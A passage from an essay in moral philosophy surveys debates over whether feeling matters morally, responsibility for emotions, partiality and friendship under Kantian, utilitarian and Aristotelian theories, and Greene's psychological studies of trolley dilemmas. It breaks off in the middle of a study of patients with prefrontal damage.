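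Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, took up the subject in *Morality and the Emotions*, his inaugural lecture at Bedford College, London, in May 1965. Hare's theory was "a paradigm target" for him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*. Bagnoli finds three explanations in the lecture for why philosophers had neglected emotion: they had thought of emotions as blind causes of action, they had accepted a Kantian picture of moral reasoning as something like applying laws, and they had supposed that moral language did little except prescribe or express.

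Williams argued that we sometimes cannot make sense of a person's moral judgements and actions without seeing the emotion that connects them. A woman might visit strangers in hospital, give money to a hospice and lose her temper with an official who wants to shorten visiting hours. She may have no principle that covers all of these actions, but they make sense once we know how she feels about her mother dying alone. Williams also doubted that people always think better of someone who helps them on principle, since a person in trouble may have needed a human gesture. If the sick neighbour wanted someone to be sorry for him, the unmoved helper did not give him everything he needed.

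### Blum, Gilligan and Oakley

As long as philosophers thought of emotions as sensations, they could leave the subject to psychologists. According to *Thinking about Feeling*, hardly anyone noticed the philosophy of emotion until the 1950s and 1960s, when Errol Bedford and George Pitcher published a few papers on it and Anthony Kenny wrote a book. By the 1980s Robert Solomon and others were arguing that emotions are judgements. If they were right, a moral theory that ignored people's emotions might be overlooking false or unfair judgements.

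In *Friendship, Altruism and Morality* (1980), Lawrence Blum answered the Kantian complaint that feelings are too changeable to rely on. He replied that this is true of moods, but that compassion and concern are directed at another person's good and can last for years. He also thought that compassion can be morally valuable even when nothing can be done. Kant admired the Stoic who stopped caring about his friend once he could no longer rescue him, but on Blum's view the friend lost something the Stoic could still have given him.

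The psychologist Carol Gilligan reached a similar conclusion from interviews. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) she criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which ranked people highest if they reasoned from universal principles. Kohlberg asked children whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford but his wife needs to survive. Jake, aged eleven, says he should, because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also eleven, looks for another way, such as a loan. She worries that if Heinz goes to prison, his wife may fall ill again with nobody to look after her. Amy scored lower than Jake, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how the people involved could go on caring for one another.

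Gilligan associated this way of thinking with women, though Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found only small differences between the sexes when they combined the studies in 2000. The ethics of care that grew out of her work does not depend on such a difference. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), reversed Kant's order of importance. She thought we first care for people naturally, as a mother cares for her child, and draw on the sense that we *ought* to care when natural caring fails. The reluctant helper's sense of duty would then be a substitute for the glad helper's natural caring. Critics reply that natural caring is strongest towards the people closest to us, so strangers would have to rely on other people's sense of duty.

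Justin Oakley (1992) gave his book the same title as Williams's lecture. He argued that an emotion combines thought, desire and feeling, that emotions have moral significance apart from anything they lead people to do, and that we are responsible for our emotions.

### The argument in numbered steps

These writers gave philosophers a way to argue against whole theories. The argument is a reductio, which rejects a view because it implies something unacceptable:

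1. If the theory is true, feeling does not matter morally.
2. Feeling does matter morally.
3. So the theory is false.

The conclusion follows if "matter" means the same in both premises. But feeling might matter as part of what makes outcomes good, as a way of noticing things, as a motive, as part of good character or as a means of learning, so we have to make the argument separately for each sense.

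If the argument is about the value of outcomes, premise 1 is false of all three traditions. Classical utilitarians value nothing except feelings, Aristotle thinks a good life is pleasant, and Kant thinks we ought to promote other people's happiness. The Stoics are a better target, since they denied that pain is bad. A narrower version of the argument has some force against Bentham. Suppose a drug could end the neighbour's grief for his late wife, with no side effects. Bentham would have to count this as pure gain, but many people would think the neighbour had lost something, because his grief is part of still loving her. Ronald de Sousa's *Moral Emotions* defends the view behind this reaction, that emotions are part of a good life and that morality would be pointless without them.

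When the argument is about noticing, premise 1 comes closer to describing Kant, who thought that pleasure and displeasure give us no knowledge of their objects. Hare's theory leaves the matter out without implying that it is unimportant. He could have said that his job was to explain what M means by "ought", not to correct her snobbery. Murdoch's best reply is that this omission does harm. M could consistently prescribe that everyone should be polite but distant to vulgar daughters-in-law, even if she were one herself. M's mistake is to describe D as vulgar, and a test of consistency will not reveal it. Anscombe similarly said that Kant's test of principles is useless until we know which descriptions of an act are relevant.

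Premise 2 is weaker here than it seems. A nurse who feels very little can learn to ask patients whether they are frightened. Feeling may be the usual way to notice such things, but not the only one.

The argument has real opponents when it concerns motives. Kant denies that sympathy can give an act moral worth, and Mill denies that a motive can make an act right. But premise 2 then contradicts what each of them has argued, so a critic must support it with a persuasive example, such as Huckleberry Finn or Michael Stocker's hospital visitor who comes only out of duty.

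The argument is strongest when it is about character. Suppose the glad helper and the reluctant helper will do the same things for the rest of their lives, and nobody will ever find out what either of them felt. Mill could call the glad helper more lovable, but hardly morally better. If the two also have the same principles and have tried equally hard to improve their feelings, Kant would have to rate them equally. Yet if the reluctant helper has despised sick people throughout, most of us would think something was morally wrong with him.

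Nothing follows about moral learning, because Aristotle, Kant and Mill all gave feeling a part in it.

Critics often combine premises about different roles of emotion in a single argument. They point out that Kant gives no moral worth to help that comes from sympathy, add that a world without sympathy would be terrible, and conclude that he was wrong. The first claim is about motives and the second is about what makes a world good. Kant could accept both, and he says in the *Doctrine of Virtue* that the world would lack a great moral adornment if people counted benevolence as morally indifferent. Mill said that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action. Critics of utilitarianism make the same mistake when they answer this claim about actions by saying that a cold person is a worse person.

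### Who has held that feeling does not matter?

Hardly anyone has held that feeling and desire are irrelevant in all five roles. Even Hare gave desire a role in moral argument. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagines a man who wants his debtor imprisoned but also owes money himself. To say that he *ought* to imprison his debtor, the man must accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. He cannot accept this, because he doesn't want to go to prison. Without that desire, Hare's argument would not move him. But Hare's early theory lacks an account of feeling as a way of seeing people or as part of good character.

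Murdoch criticized Hare and Stuart Hampshire, another Oxford philosopher, whom she admired and thought the subtler of the two. But she and Williams both described the view they attacked as Kantian, and Bagnoli thinks this was unfair to Kant. In *The Predicament of Temporality*, a later study of Williams, Bagnoli (2025) judges his criticisms of Kant "largely inconclusive", though she thinks they rule out some modern versions of Kant's ethics. That seems right about emotion. Williams had a good case against philosophers who took the idea of universal law from the *Groundwork* and ignored what Kant wrote later about respect, sympathy and conscience.

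### Can we be answerable for what we do not choose?

The main objection to premise 2 is that people are morally answerable only for what they can control. Nobody can decide to stop being angry the way they can decide to sit down. If neither the glad helper nor the unmoved helper can control how they feel, it seems wrong to think better or worse of either. This objection applies only to the roles that involve assessing people, since the neighbour's pain is bad whether or not anyone is responsible for it.

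In *Involuntary Sins* (1985), Robert Adams rejects the principle behind the objection. He describes two people who have wronged each other about equally. One did it through his actions, while the other has behaved almost impeccably but is self-righteous and cares more about being in the right than about the friendship. The self-righteous man may apologise profusely while congratulating himself on his humility. The fault is in his motive, which he cannot drop at will and may not know he has, rather than in his choice to do his duty. The reluctant helper would be like this if he visited a neighbour he had quarrelled with in order to feel superior to him.

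A common compromise, close to Aristotle's view of character, is that we are responsible for our feelings because of what we did or failed to do earlier. Against this, Adams asks you to imagine discovering that you resent a woman who has made great sacrifices for you. You may have treated her badly before, but because you were already ungrateful. You failed to fight your ingratitude because you had not noticed it, and you had not noticed it because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth. You did not choose that priority either. Every choice that might explain the fault depends on another fault that was not a choice.

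He adds that even the credit we give people for trying to improve depends on something they do not choose. If a man struggled to overcome his contempt for other people only because he was curious whether he could, we would not admire him for it.

People are still not answerable for everything about themselves. Adams proposes that we are directly responsible for a state of mind if it is about something and we are responding to enough information to appreciate that thing's moral worth. Hunger does not qualify, and neither do many of the feelings of small children. An inconvenient desire is not always a fault, either. Someone who wakes up wanting to go to the beach when she ought to go to work has done nothing wrong, because there is nothing bad about beaches. The reluctant helper's wish for a quiet evening is likewise innocent, though contempt for the sick would not be.

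Adams is less convincing about a man who grew up in the Hitler Youth and sincerely believes that certain people have no rights. The philosopher Alan Donagan thought such a man might not be to blame, since his education was at fault. Adams thinks the man deserves blame because he knows these people are human beings and needs no other evidence of their rights, though Adams allows that he is also a victim and has a claim to mercy. But the man's teachers had trained him from childhood to disregard that evidence, so it is doubtful that he could appreciate it.

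Blum takes the milder position that we may criticise people for their feelings and think poorly of them, but not blame them, because blame implies that they could have willed otherwise. Adams replies that thinking poorly of someone for being selfish is already a kind of unspoken blame. He agrees that the state should never punish anyone merely for a feeling, and thinks that reproaching people is often unkind or none of our business, even when they deserve it.

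He doesn't wish we had more control over our feelings, either. Our impulses are often better than our principles. If we could silence those impulses whenever we liked, fanatics would find us easier to recruit, and Huckleberry Finn would have handed Jim over.

In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith argues that we are answerable for an attitude if it reflects our judgement of what matters. It then makes sense to ask us to justify the attitude, as it would not with a headache. She gives the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget, but her friend could reasonably be hurt, because what we remember tends to show what we care about. Her account depends on the view that emotions reflect judgements, so it has trouble with emotions that go against a person's judgement, such as terror of flying in someone who believes it is safe. Smith can say that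 this person still regards flying as dangerous in some way, but then it is less clear that they should have to answer for that judgement.

Critics have also objected that this kind of responsibility is superficial, because we can say that a man has bad attitudes just as we can say that a knife is blunt, without blaming either. Smith replies that when we criticise someone morally, we demand a justification from them, but we don't demand one from a knife. Christopher Bennett (2013), in *Morality and the Emotions*, reports that Smith's later essay *Guilty Thoughts* answers two further objections, that thoughts harm nobody and that people need a private inner life free from moral demands.

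The reductio does not depend on Adams or Smith being right about blame. Even if Blum is right that we may criticise people for their feelings but not blame them, those feelings still help to determine how good they are, which is the whole of premise 2's claim about character. Control matters much more when the argument is about how much credit someone deserves for an act.

### Could the intuition be wrong?

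A defender of the theory can also reverse the argument and say that if the theory is true and implies that feeling does not matter, then feeling does not matter, however strongly we are inclined to think otherwise. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether we are more confident in the theory or in premise 2.

The defender should explain why premise 2 seems true. One explanation is that we like warm people and mistake our liking for moral approval, which Kant and Mill both distinguished from it. Another is that feelings are usually good evidence of what people will do. Even when a philosopher tells us to imagine two helpers who will always behave the same way, we may still expect the colder one to let somebody down.

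These explanations are plausible for a lack of warmth, but much less so for ill will. Suppose a kind man suffers a brain injury and no longer feels pity for anyone, but carries on helping people because he still thinks he should. We would be sorry for him, but few of us would think he had become a worse man. Now suppose a man brings his sick neighbour soup every day and is secretly delighted each time to find him weaker, though he will never harm him or let his delight show. To reject premise 2 altogether, we would have to say there is nothing morally wrong with this second man. Kant would not have said so, since he counted joy in other people's misfortunes as a vice. Mill could say that such delight is a bad disposition because people who feel it usually do harm, but that would not explain what is wrong with it in someone who never will.

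## Can someone who follows a moral theory still be a friend?

The man who brings soup and secretly enjoys his neighbour's decline does everything a friend would do, but nobody would call him a friend. People want their friends to help them out of affection for them in particular. Kantians and utilitarians hold that everyone matters equally from the moral point of view. Someone who took this to heart might start to see his friends with detachment, as people he has to justify favouring. Philosophers call it alienation when the way a moral theory requires a person to think cuts him off from his own affections and commitments.

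### A fire, a hospital visit and a rescue

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin imagines that he can save only one person from a burning building, either a chambermaid or François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is then conceiving his book *Telemachus*. Godwin would save Fénelon, because the book will cure thousands of readers of error and vice, and they will benefit others in turn. He then supposes that the chambermaid is his wife, his mother or his benefactor, and concludes that he should still save Fénelon. He asks what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that could change whose life is more valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that Godwin gives Fénelon's life more weight only because of the other people it will help, not because he thinks an archbishop matters more in himself.

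Godwin meant the case to support impartiality, against people who think family ties or gratitude can settle what justice requires. In a later edition, in the book headed *Principles of Society*, the servant is a valet, and Godwin imagines that the valet might be his brother or father. He adds that if he were the valet, he ought to choose to die. He also argues that two men cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, since the first man's benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the second's. This argument works only if preferring someone means judging him better than other people, but a woman who pulls her mother out of the fire need not think her mother is a better person than Fénelon.

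Later philosophers have mostly used the case to argue that Godwin's view leads to absurd conclusions. He could answer that we rarely have to choose whom to pull from a fire. But Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries can prevent deaths by giving money away. If so, a father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons faces a similar choice, because he could use the money to help save someone's life.

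*The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (Stocker, 1976) is about why people help their friends, not which people they should help. In Stocker's example, you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. He has crossed the city to come, and you tell him what a good friend he is. He replies that he always tries to do his duty, or what he thinks will be best. You take this for modesty, but as you talk it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up, rather than because you are friends.

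The case counts against Kantians if Smith came out of duty, and against utilitarians if he was looking for the person he could cheer up most easily. Stocker uses "schizophrenia" to mean a split between what moves a person and what he thinks justifies his actions. He begins with an egoist who wants only his own pleasure. Love is one of the greatest pleasures, so the egoist has good reason to want it. But loving someone means caring about her for her own sake, which he cannot do while his own pleasure is his only aim. A utilitarian who is moved only by the total amount of pleasure has the same problem, because anyone else who produced as much pleasure would do just as well. Counting love itself as a good, as G. E. Moore did, does not help, because someone who aims at producing love still leaves out the person he is supposed to love. So followers of these theories must either go without love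 or be moved by something other than what they think justifies their lives.

In an essay reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams describes a man who can save only one of two people in danger and saves his wife. Williams doesn't object to the rescue. But if the man's full reason is that she is his wife and that morality allows a husband to put his wife first in such an emergency, Williams thinks he has "one thought too many". His wife, Williams says, might have hoped he would act just on the thought that she is his wife. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Williams is attacking the assumption that every particular obligation must follow from a general one. This makes Kantians an obvious target, even though they would allow the rescue. The case counts against utilitarians only if they expect their standard of rightness to guide how people think.

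On Susan Wolf's reading (2012), the worry is not only about timing, so it is not fully answered by the natural reply that no decent man would stop to think about permissibility while his wife was drowning. She might also be dismayed to learn that he had settled the question beforehand, and would have let her drown if he had reached a different answer.

### Can a friend act from duty?

Marcia Baron replied to Stocker in *The Alleged Moral Repugnance of Acting from Duty* (1984). She agreed that something is wrong with Smith but doubted that the problem is his acting from duty. We tend to imagine that he feels no affection and treats the visit as a chore. If he is fond of you, it is much less clear why you should be offended that he also thinks he ought to come. Baron also thought that acting from duty is valuable less in single acts than as a lasting commitment to living as one should. That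 commitment can govern a person's conduct while other motives move her from day to day.

Baron is right about many friends. If Smith is tired and dreads hospitals, and reminds himself that you don't leave a friend alone for three weeks, few patients would mind that he needed the reminder. But this Smith is thinking about what he owes to a friend, while Stocker's Smith would apparently have visited anyone in the same condition.

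Stocker himself gives duty a place among people who love each other. In a note, he writes that members of a family that is doing well help one another without thinking about duty, but when their affection wears thin, duty can secure some minimum of what love normally provides. He adds that how often someone acts towards a relative from duty instead of love roughly measures how much love is missing. Kantians can agree that duty serves as a fallback, but they disagree with Stocker about whether it has any role while love still moves people to help.

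A later article, Baron's *Impartiality and friendship* (1991), argues that critics often confuse the levels at which a person might be impartial. Brad Hooker separates three of them: applying rules, deciding what to do, and choosing which rules to have. An impartial person could choose a rule that parents must look after their own children, and parents who followed it would be partial. Smith's mistake is to let impartial concern decide whom he visits. This distinction doesn't answer Wolf's version of Williams's case, in which the husband loves his wife but thinks his loyalty to her needs approval from an impartial point of view.

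Barbara Herman's first reply used her idea of duty as a limiting condition, which lets people act from affection as long as what they do is permissible. The husband can then save his wife simply because he loves her. Herman came to think this reply was not enough, because her critics wanted Kantians to find moral value in attachments and she had shown only that Kantians can tolerate them.

In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) and a later essay, Herman therefore proposed a different picture of how people deliberate. On the usual picture, a person has a number of separate interests, each with a certain weight, and morality always weighs the most. A man's love for his wife then loses every time it conflicts with duty. Herman instead describes a "deliberative field", made up of everything a person cares about and the principles by which they order it. Interests change one another within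 the field. Wilson (2009), in *Moral Deliberation and Desire Development*, gives the example of a man who wants a better job but also values his marriage. He has come to think of a better job as one that leaves him time with his wife, so he no longer wants a job that would keep him away from home and doesn't have to weigh one against his marriage. Similarly, in Martin's review of Herman's *Moral Literacy*, a vegetarian's craving for a chicken tamale affects her dinner plans only as a wish for something Mexican with a texture like chicken.

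Herman thinks that moral principles shape attachments in the same way, and that much of this happens before we reflect. Hunger begins as a bodily agitation and gradually becomes a desire for particular foods, shaped by a person's health, religion and manners. Likewise, a father's wish for his son to do well develops together with his sense of what other children may claim, so he does not start with a raw wish to favour his son and then hold it back for their sake. If so, he does not have to look at his son from an outside point of view, because what he wants for him already includes moral limits.

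Wilson likes this account of desire but denies that it answers the critics. The deliberative field by itself changes little, since a person who reflects will still see that any of his attachments might have to give way to morality. The account of how desires develop does more, but it does not show that love for one's family will survive the process, because that depends on what the moral principles require. If the duty to help others were as open-ended as Susan Wolf has suggested, a father whose desires had adapted to it might have hardly any special concern left for his son. Kantians also think that people should examine their desires and not simply accept the ones they grew up with. So the father still needs a reason to think his special concern is justified, and the critics think he should not need one.

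Martin has a different objection. On her reading, Herman thinks that treating something as a possible reason for acting means regarding it as sufficient justification. But people often act for reasons they consider poor. Someone might cover for a friend who has missed work again, knowing that friendship is not a good enough excuse.

Wilson's own defence returns to arguments that Herman had rejected as too indirect. One is that we can help people more effectively if we know them well. Another is that people without close relationships would lose the psychological health they need to act morally at all. Kant similarly argued that sound judgement depends on having friends we can speak to frankly. But these would be dreadful reasons to give in some situations. If a father's wife asked why he was helping their son with his homework, he could hardly say that he had a general obligation to help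 people and was well placed to help this one. Wilson replies that the father need not be acting on these reasons. He helps because he loves his son, and would give the indirect justification only if someone asked for one. He can value his son for his own sake and still think there are limits to what he may do for him, just as we can value a painting for itself without thinking it worth a human life.

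This seems right, so Wilson's Kantian father resembles the utilitarians who justify love indirectly. But he has an advantage over them, because Kant's duty to help others does not require him to do as much good as possible. He therefore need not wonder whether each evening of homework was the best use of his time.

### How utilitarians make room for love

Godwin later changed his mind about affection, but not about the fire. In 1800, three years after the death of his wife, the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, he listed three errors in the first edition of his book: neglecting pleasure and pain as the basis of morality, thinking that judgement rather than feeling moves people to act, and condemning the private affections without qualification. He said that reading Hume had corrected the last two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he came to think that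 our attachments help us know what would benefit people and give us a motive that we can extend beyond our families. When Samuel Parr attacked him in a sermon, he replied that cases as extraordinary as the fire were unlikely to weaken affection in ordinary life. He only wished he had used the more persuasive example of Brutus condemning his own sons.

The later Godwin would want you to love your mother and still think you should leave her in the fire. These views are consistent, since a motive that usually does good can sometimes lead people to act wrongly. It is less clear that someone could hold both and go on loving her mother in the same way.

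In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare tried to explain how a utilitarian can still be a friend by separating two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow firm dispositions, such as loyalty to their friends, without asking what would be best overall. At the critical level, they ask which dispositions it would be best to have. A being with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom Hare calls the archangel, could do all its thinking at the critical level. Human beings can't, because they have too little time and information and too easily make excuses for themselves. Hare thought critical thinking would support special care for one's own children, because if mothers tried to care equally for every child in the world, their sense of responsibility would become so diluted that children would be worse off.

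Williams objected that people cannot keep the two levels apart so neatly. A mother does not experience her love as a device for producing welfare, and it is hard to see how she could regard it that way one day and forget about it the next. Stocker has a similar doubt about egoists who try to forget their egoism in order to love someone. They would need a mental alarm clock to remind them now and then to check whether love was still giving them enough pleasure. He also thinks that once people believe love needs some further justification, they can keep loving only through something like self-deception.

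Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) is the best-known attempt to show that no self-deception is necessary. His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to live in whatever way does the most good, but has no fixed view about how he should think from day to day. Without deceiving himself, he normally acts out of love, friendship or interest in his work, but he would try to change his life if he came to believe it no longer did the most good. Similarly, a tennis player may play better when he concentrates on the game rather than on winning, although he still wants to win and would change his approach if he kept losing.

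Railton's example is Juan, whose wife, Linda, lives in another city. They usually see each other every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed, and Juan decides to make an extra trip, although the money could help pay for a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton accepts that Juan might have done more good by giving the money away, and that the trip would then have been wrong. But Juan might have to love Linda less to stay at home, and this could make him do less good over his whole life. He may therefore be right to remain the kind of man who makes the trip.

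Frank Jackson (1991) makes a more direct case for favouring the people close to us. He compares us to police officers controlling a crowd, who do better if each watches one section than if all of them watch everyone. He argues that we should usually concentrate on our friends and family because we know them best. Wilson's Kantian and the later Godwin rely on similar reasoning. This reasoning is persuasive about comforting a friend, which requires knowing the friend well, but much less so about spending money. A parent can see that a distant child needs clean water more than his own child needs piano lessons, even if he knows little else about the distant child.

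### Friendship with a condition attached

In *Indirect Consequentialism, Friendship, and the Problem of Alienation* (1995), Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley grant that Railton's consequentialist can act out of affection, but they object to the condition on which he keeps his friends. They argue that what would end a relationship helps to determine what kind of relationship it is. Suppose a young lawyer has become fond of an older colleague but would drop him if he stopped being useful to her career. She may enjoy his company and even go out of her way for him, but he would be wrong to think of her as a friend. Railton's consequentialist would likewise give up any friendship that was no longer part of the life that did the most good. Cocking and Oakley conclude that he has no real friends, even if he rarely thinks about this condition.

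One answer is that nearly all friendships have conditions. Most of us would break with a friend who was beating his children, and our friends would hardly want us to be friends unconditionally. A Kantian has conditions too, since she will not lie for a friend when lying is wrong. So the limits on Juan's love for Linda do not by themselves show that it isn't love.

But it matters whether the condition concerns the friend himself. If you leave a friend because he beats his children, you are responding to something about him. Railton's consequentialist might have to leave a friend who had done nothing wrong, and whom he loved as much as ever, because a stranger needed his time more. The friend could do nothing to prevent this, and in that respect he is worse off than the lawyer's colleague, who can at least try to remain useful.

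Elinor Mason (1998) gives the utilitarian a better answer. She argues that the condition should apply to a general disposition to have friends, not to each friendship. If people do the most good by being disposed to form deep friendships, a consequentialist should have that disposition. Someone who has it does not drop a friend whenever he could do more good elsewhere. He would try to change only if having close friends turned out to be a bad way to live in general. This makes his friendships about as secure as other people's.

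He will then sometimes stay loyal to a friend while believing that his own moral theory counts this as wrong, which is the kind of split Stocker complained about. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, thinks the split need not be as disruptive as Stocker's name for it suggests, and that Stocker does not show it to be a reductio of modern theories. Juan could probably live with it. He might feel uneasy about the village whenever he bought a train ticket, but many people who have never heard of utilitarianism feel the same unease.

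### Does Aristotle's good person love his friends or himself?

Aristotle seems better placed because he never asks people to justify friendship from an impartial point of view. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if he had every other good. Cottingham (1998) explains in *Impartiality* that Aristotelians justify partiality by appealing to virtues that people need in order to develop as human beings, including those involved in friendship.

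But this suggests another way of ignoring a friend. Aristotle says that virtuous people act "for the sake of the noble", and that everything we do aims at living well. Suppose Smith had told you in hospital that he came because visiting the sick is noble, or because he wanted to flourish and friendship is part of a flourishing life. That might have seemed worse than hearing that he came out of duty. Simon Keller has argued that virtue ethics is "self-effacing", meaning that people who follow it must sometimes avoid being moved by the considerations that, according to the theory, justify their acts. Stocker brought the same charge against Kantians and utilitarians, and *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement* (Barry, 2016) discusses whether virtue ethics is any better off than their theories.

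Aristotle's best reply comes from his account of friendship in Books 8 and 9. He thinks people become friends because they are useful to each other, enjoy each other's company, or admire each other's character. Friends of the first two kinds love each other only incidentally, for what they get, and they part when they stop getting it. Only good people who love each other's character are friends in the full sense, and each wishes the other well for the other's own sake. His clearest example of unselfish love is mothers who give their children to others to raise. They are content to see their children doing well, even if the children never know who they are and give them nothing in return.

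If caring about a friend for his own sake is part of living well, then living well is not a separate benefit we get from him. A person who visited a friend only to improve her own life would not have the kind of friendship that improves it. Similarly, sitting with a sick friend is noble because he is frightened and wants company, so someone who sees that it is noble is already paying attention to him and doesn't also need to think about how noble it is of her to come.

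One passage makes this reply harder to accept. In Book 9, Aristotle says that a good person will give up money, honours and even his life for his friends, but that in doing so he assigns himself the greater good, because his friend gets the money while he gets what is noble. He may even let his friend perform a noble act in his place, since causing a friend to act well can be nobler than acting himself. This sounds like someone keeping a record of his own moral gains. But Aristotle is answering people who use "self-lover" as an insult, and he wants to show that a good person loves himself in a way nobody should object to. The passage allows, but does not require, us to read him as describing what generous people gain rather than what they are trying to gain.

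Aristotle also makes friendship conditional on the friend's character. If a friend becomes bad, Aristotle thinks we should first try to help him improve. We may leave him if he is beyond help, but should still show him some consideration for the sake of the past friendship. Cocking and Oakley's objection has less force against this condition because it concerns the friend himself. But many ordinary friendships don't meet it. The sick neighbour may be vain, lazy and bad-tempered, and the glad helper may love him anyway. Aristotle's theory has trouble explaining why such love is so good.

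### What each theory gives up

Philosophers who call themselves partialists think that some partiality is morally admirable and that no impartial principle explains why. Philosophers from Lawrence Blum in 1980 to Diane Jeske in 2025 have defended the claim that partiality can be admirable, or even a duty. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article treats whether such partiality rests on something impartial as the main issue between partialists and their opponents. Godwin's fire is a good test because the three traditions disagree about what you may do in it as well as how you should feel.

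Standard utilitarians have to say that you ought to save Fénelon. They can add that a good daughter would save her mother, that nobody should blame her, and that the world is better for having such daughters. But they can't say that she did the right thing, unless they judge acts by the rules that would be best for everyone to follow, as Hooker does. David Brink suggests that utilitarians could instead say that she morally ought to save Fénelon, but that moral reasons do not always outweigh other reasons. Few utilitarians have wanted to give morality so little authority. Sophie Grace Chappell objects that love is one of the greatest goods, and that it makes no sense to distribute it evenly. This shows that nobody could love everyone equally, but a utilitarian can still ask why love should determine whom we rescue.

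Kantians can let you save your mother from a fire without a second thought, since the duty to help others does not require you to help whoever is most useful. But they must give up the idea that a friend or a parent could ever come before duty. If your mother needed you to push someone else back into the flames, you would have to refuse, and most mothers would want you to. Some people will still feel, with Williams, that love is not quite wholehearted if it always has this limit, though everyone else would find a love without the limit frightening.

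Aristotle has the least difficulty with the case of the mother. He thinks that justice itself demands more of us the closer we are to someone, so it is worse to refuse help to a brother than to a stranger, and worse to strike your father than to strike anyone else. He has much less to say about what we owe strangers. If the chambermaid is a stranger, Godwin would leave her behind because she is less useful than Fénelon, and you have no special tie to her that would count against this on Aristotle's view. A Kantian would insist that her life has the same worth as Fénelon's, whether or not anyone there loves her.

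## Do experiments show that moral judgement needs feeling, or that feeling distorts it?

Godwin used the fire to argue about whom we ought to save. Psychologists have put similar cases to volunteers to find out how people decide. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Joshua Greene, a psychologist who trained as a philosopher, argues that emotion drives the judgements Kantians typically make, while calculation drives the ones utilitarians typically make.

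### Why people will flip a switch but not push

Greene starts from two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you hit a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think you may hit the switch. In the second, you are on a footbridge next to a large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people think you may not push him, although the numbers are the same.

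Suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that the diverted trolley will still reach the five unless the body of the man on the side track stops it. Diverting the trolley then uses him as a means, and most people still approve. This counts against a Kantian who might explain the difference between diverting the trolley and pushing the stranger by saying that pushing him uses him as a means.

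Greene thinks the idea of pushing someone to his death sets off an emotional alarm that the idea of hitting a switch does not. By emotion he means a quick, automatic response that inclines us to act in a certain way. He contrasts it with neutral representations that we can combine freely as we reason. He accepts Hume's view that all moral judgement has some emotional component, but he suspects that the emotion behind utilitarian judgements works like a currency, which we can weigh and trade, rather than like an alarm.

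Greene also argues that Kantian philosophy is largely rationalisation. People feel that pushing is wrong, and philosophers then construct principles to justify the feeling. One objection is that a judgement based on feeling isn't Kantian. Greene answers with a story about islanders whose dictionary defines water as a liquid, and who therefore refuse to believe that ice is water. He suggests that philosophers may be just as wrong about what Kantian ethics is. The story shows that this is possible, but Greene would need evidence about how people arrive at Kantian principles to show that it is true, and most of his evidence is about how they respond to trolley problems.

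### Scanning people as they decide

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, who answered 60 questions in a brain scanner. Some questions, such as whether to travel by bus or train, had no moral content. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the proposed act would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than merely diverting an existing threat. The footbridge case and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat were personal, while keeping the money from a lost wallet was impersonal.

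Three areas of the brain that earlier research had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the other questions, and areas linked to working memory were less active. But the three areas are also active when people think about other people's minds, so their activity is weak evidence of emotion. In a follow-up with five participants, emotional words did not significantly activate them. The researchers used this to rule out upsetting words in the dilemmas as the cause of their result, but it also makes it less certain that the activity reflected emotion.

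The participants also took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, as if they had to overcome a feeling first. But when Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that a few easy questions had produced the difference, because people quickly rejected harms that had no good purpose. Where there was a real conflict, both answers took equally long. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) conceded the point but cited a newer experiment in which he and his colleagues gave people a distracting second task. The task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their other answers. This suggests that utilitarian answers take more effort, though the distraction did not make them less common.

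Brain scans can't show whether a feeling causes a judgement or follows from it. Kant would have expected some feeling to follow, since he thought that recognising a moral requirement produces respect. To find out whether feeling affects judgement, researchers need to study people who have lost some of their capacity to feel.

### Patients who feel less

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. The damage occurred in adulthood, from tumour surgery or burst blood vessels. Their intelligence was largely intact, but a neuropsychologist rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people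 with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered 50 questions, 21 of them about personal moral dilemmas.

The groups did not differ on the impersonal dilemmas. They did not differ either on eight personal dilemmas that nearly everyone finds easy, such as whether to abandon your baby because caring for it is a burden. All the patients said no. The difference appeared in the 13 hard cases, such as smothering your baby so that its crying doesn't lead soldiers to a whole group in hiding. In these the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of approving, that ratio would give a patient a 54% chance. (Greene describes the patients as making about five times more utilitarian judgements, which confuses odds with frequency.)

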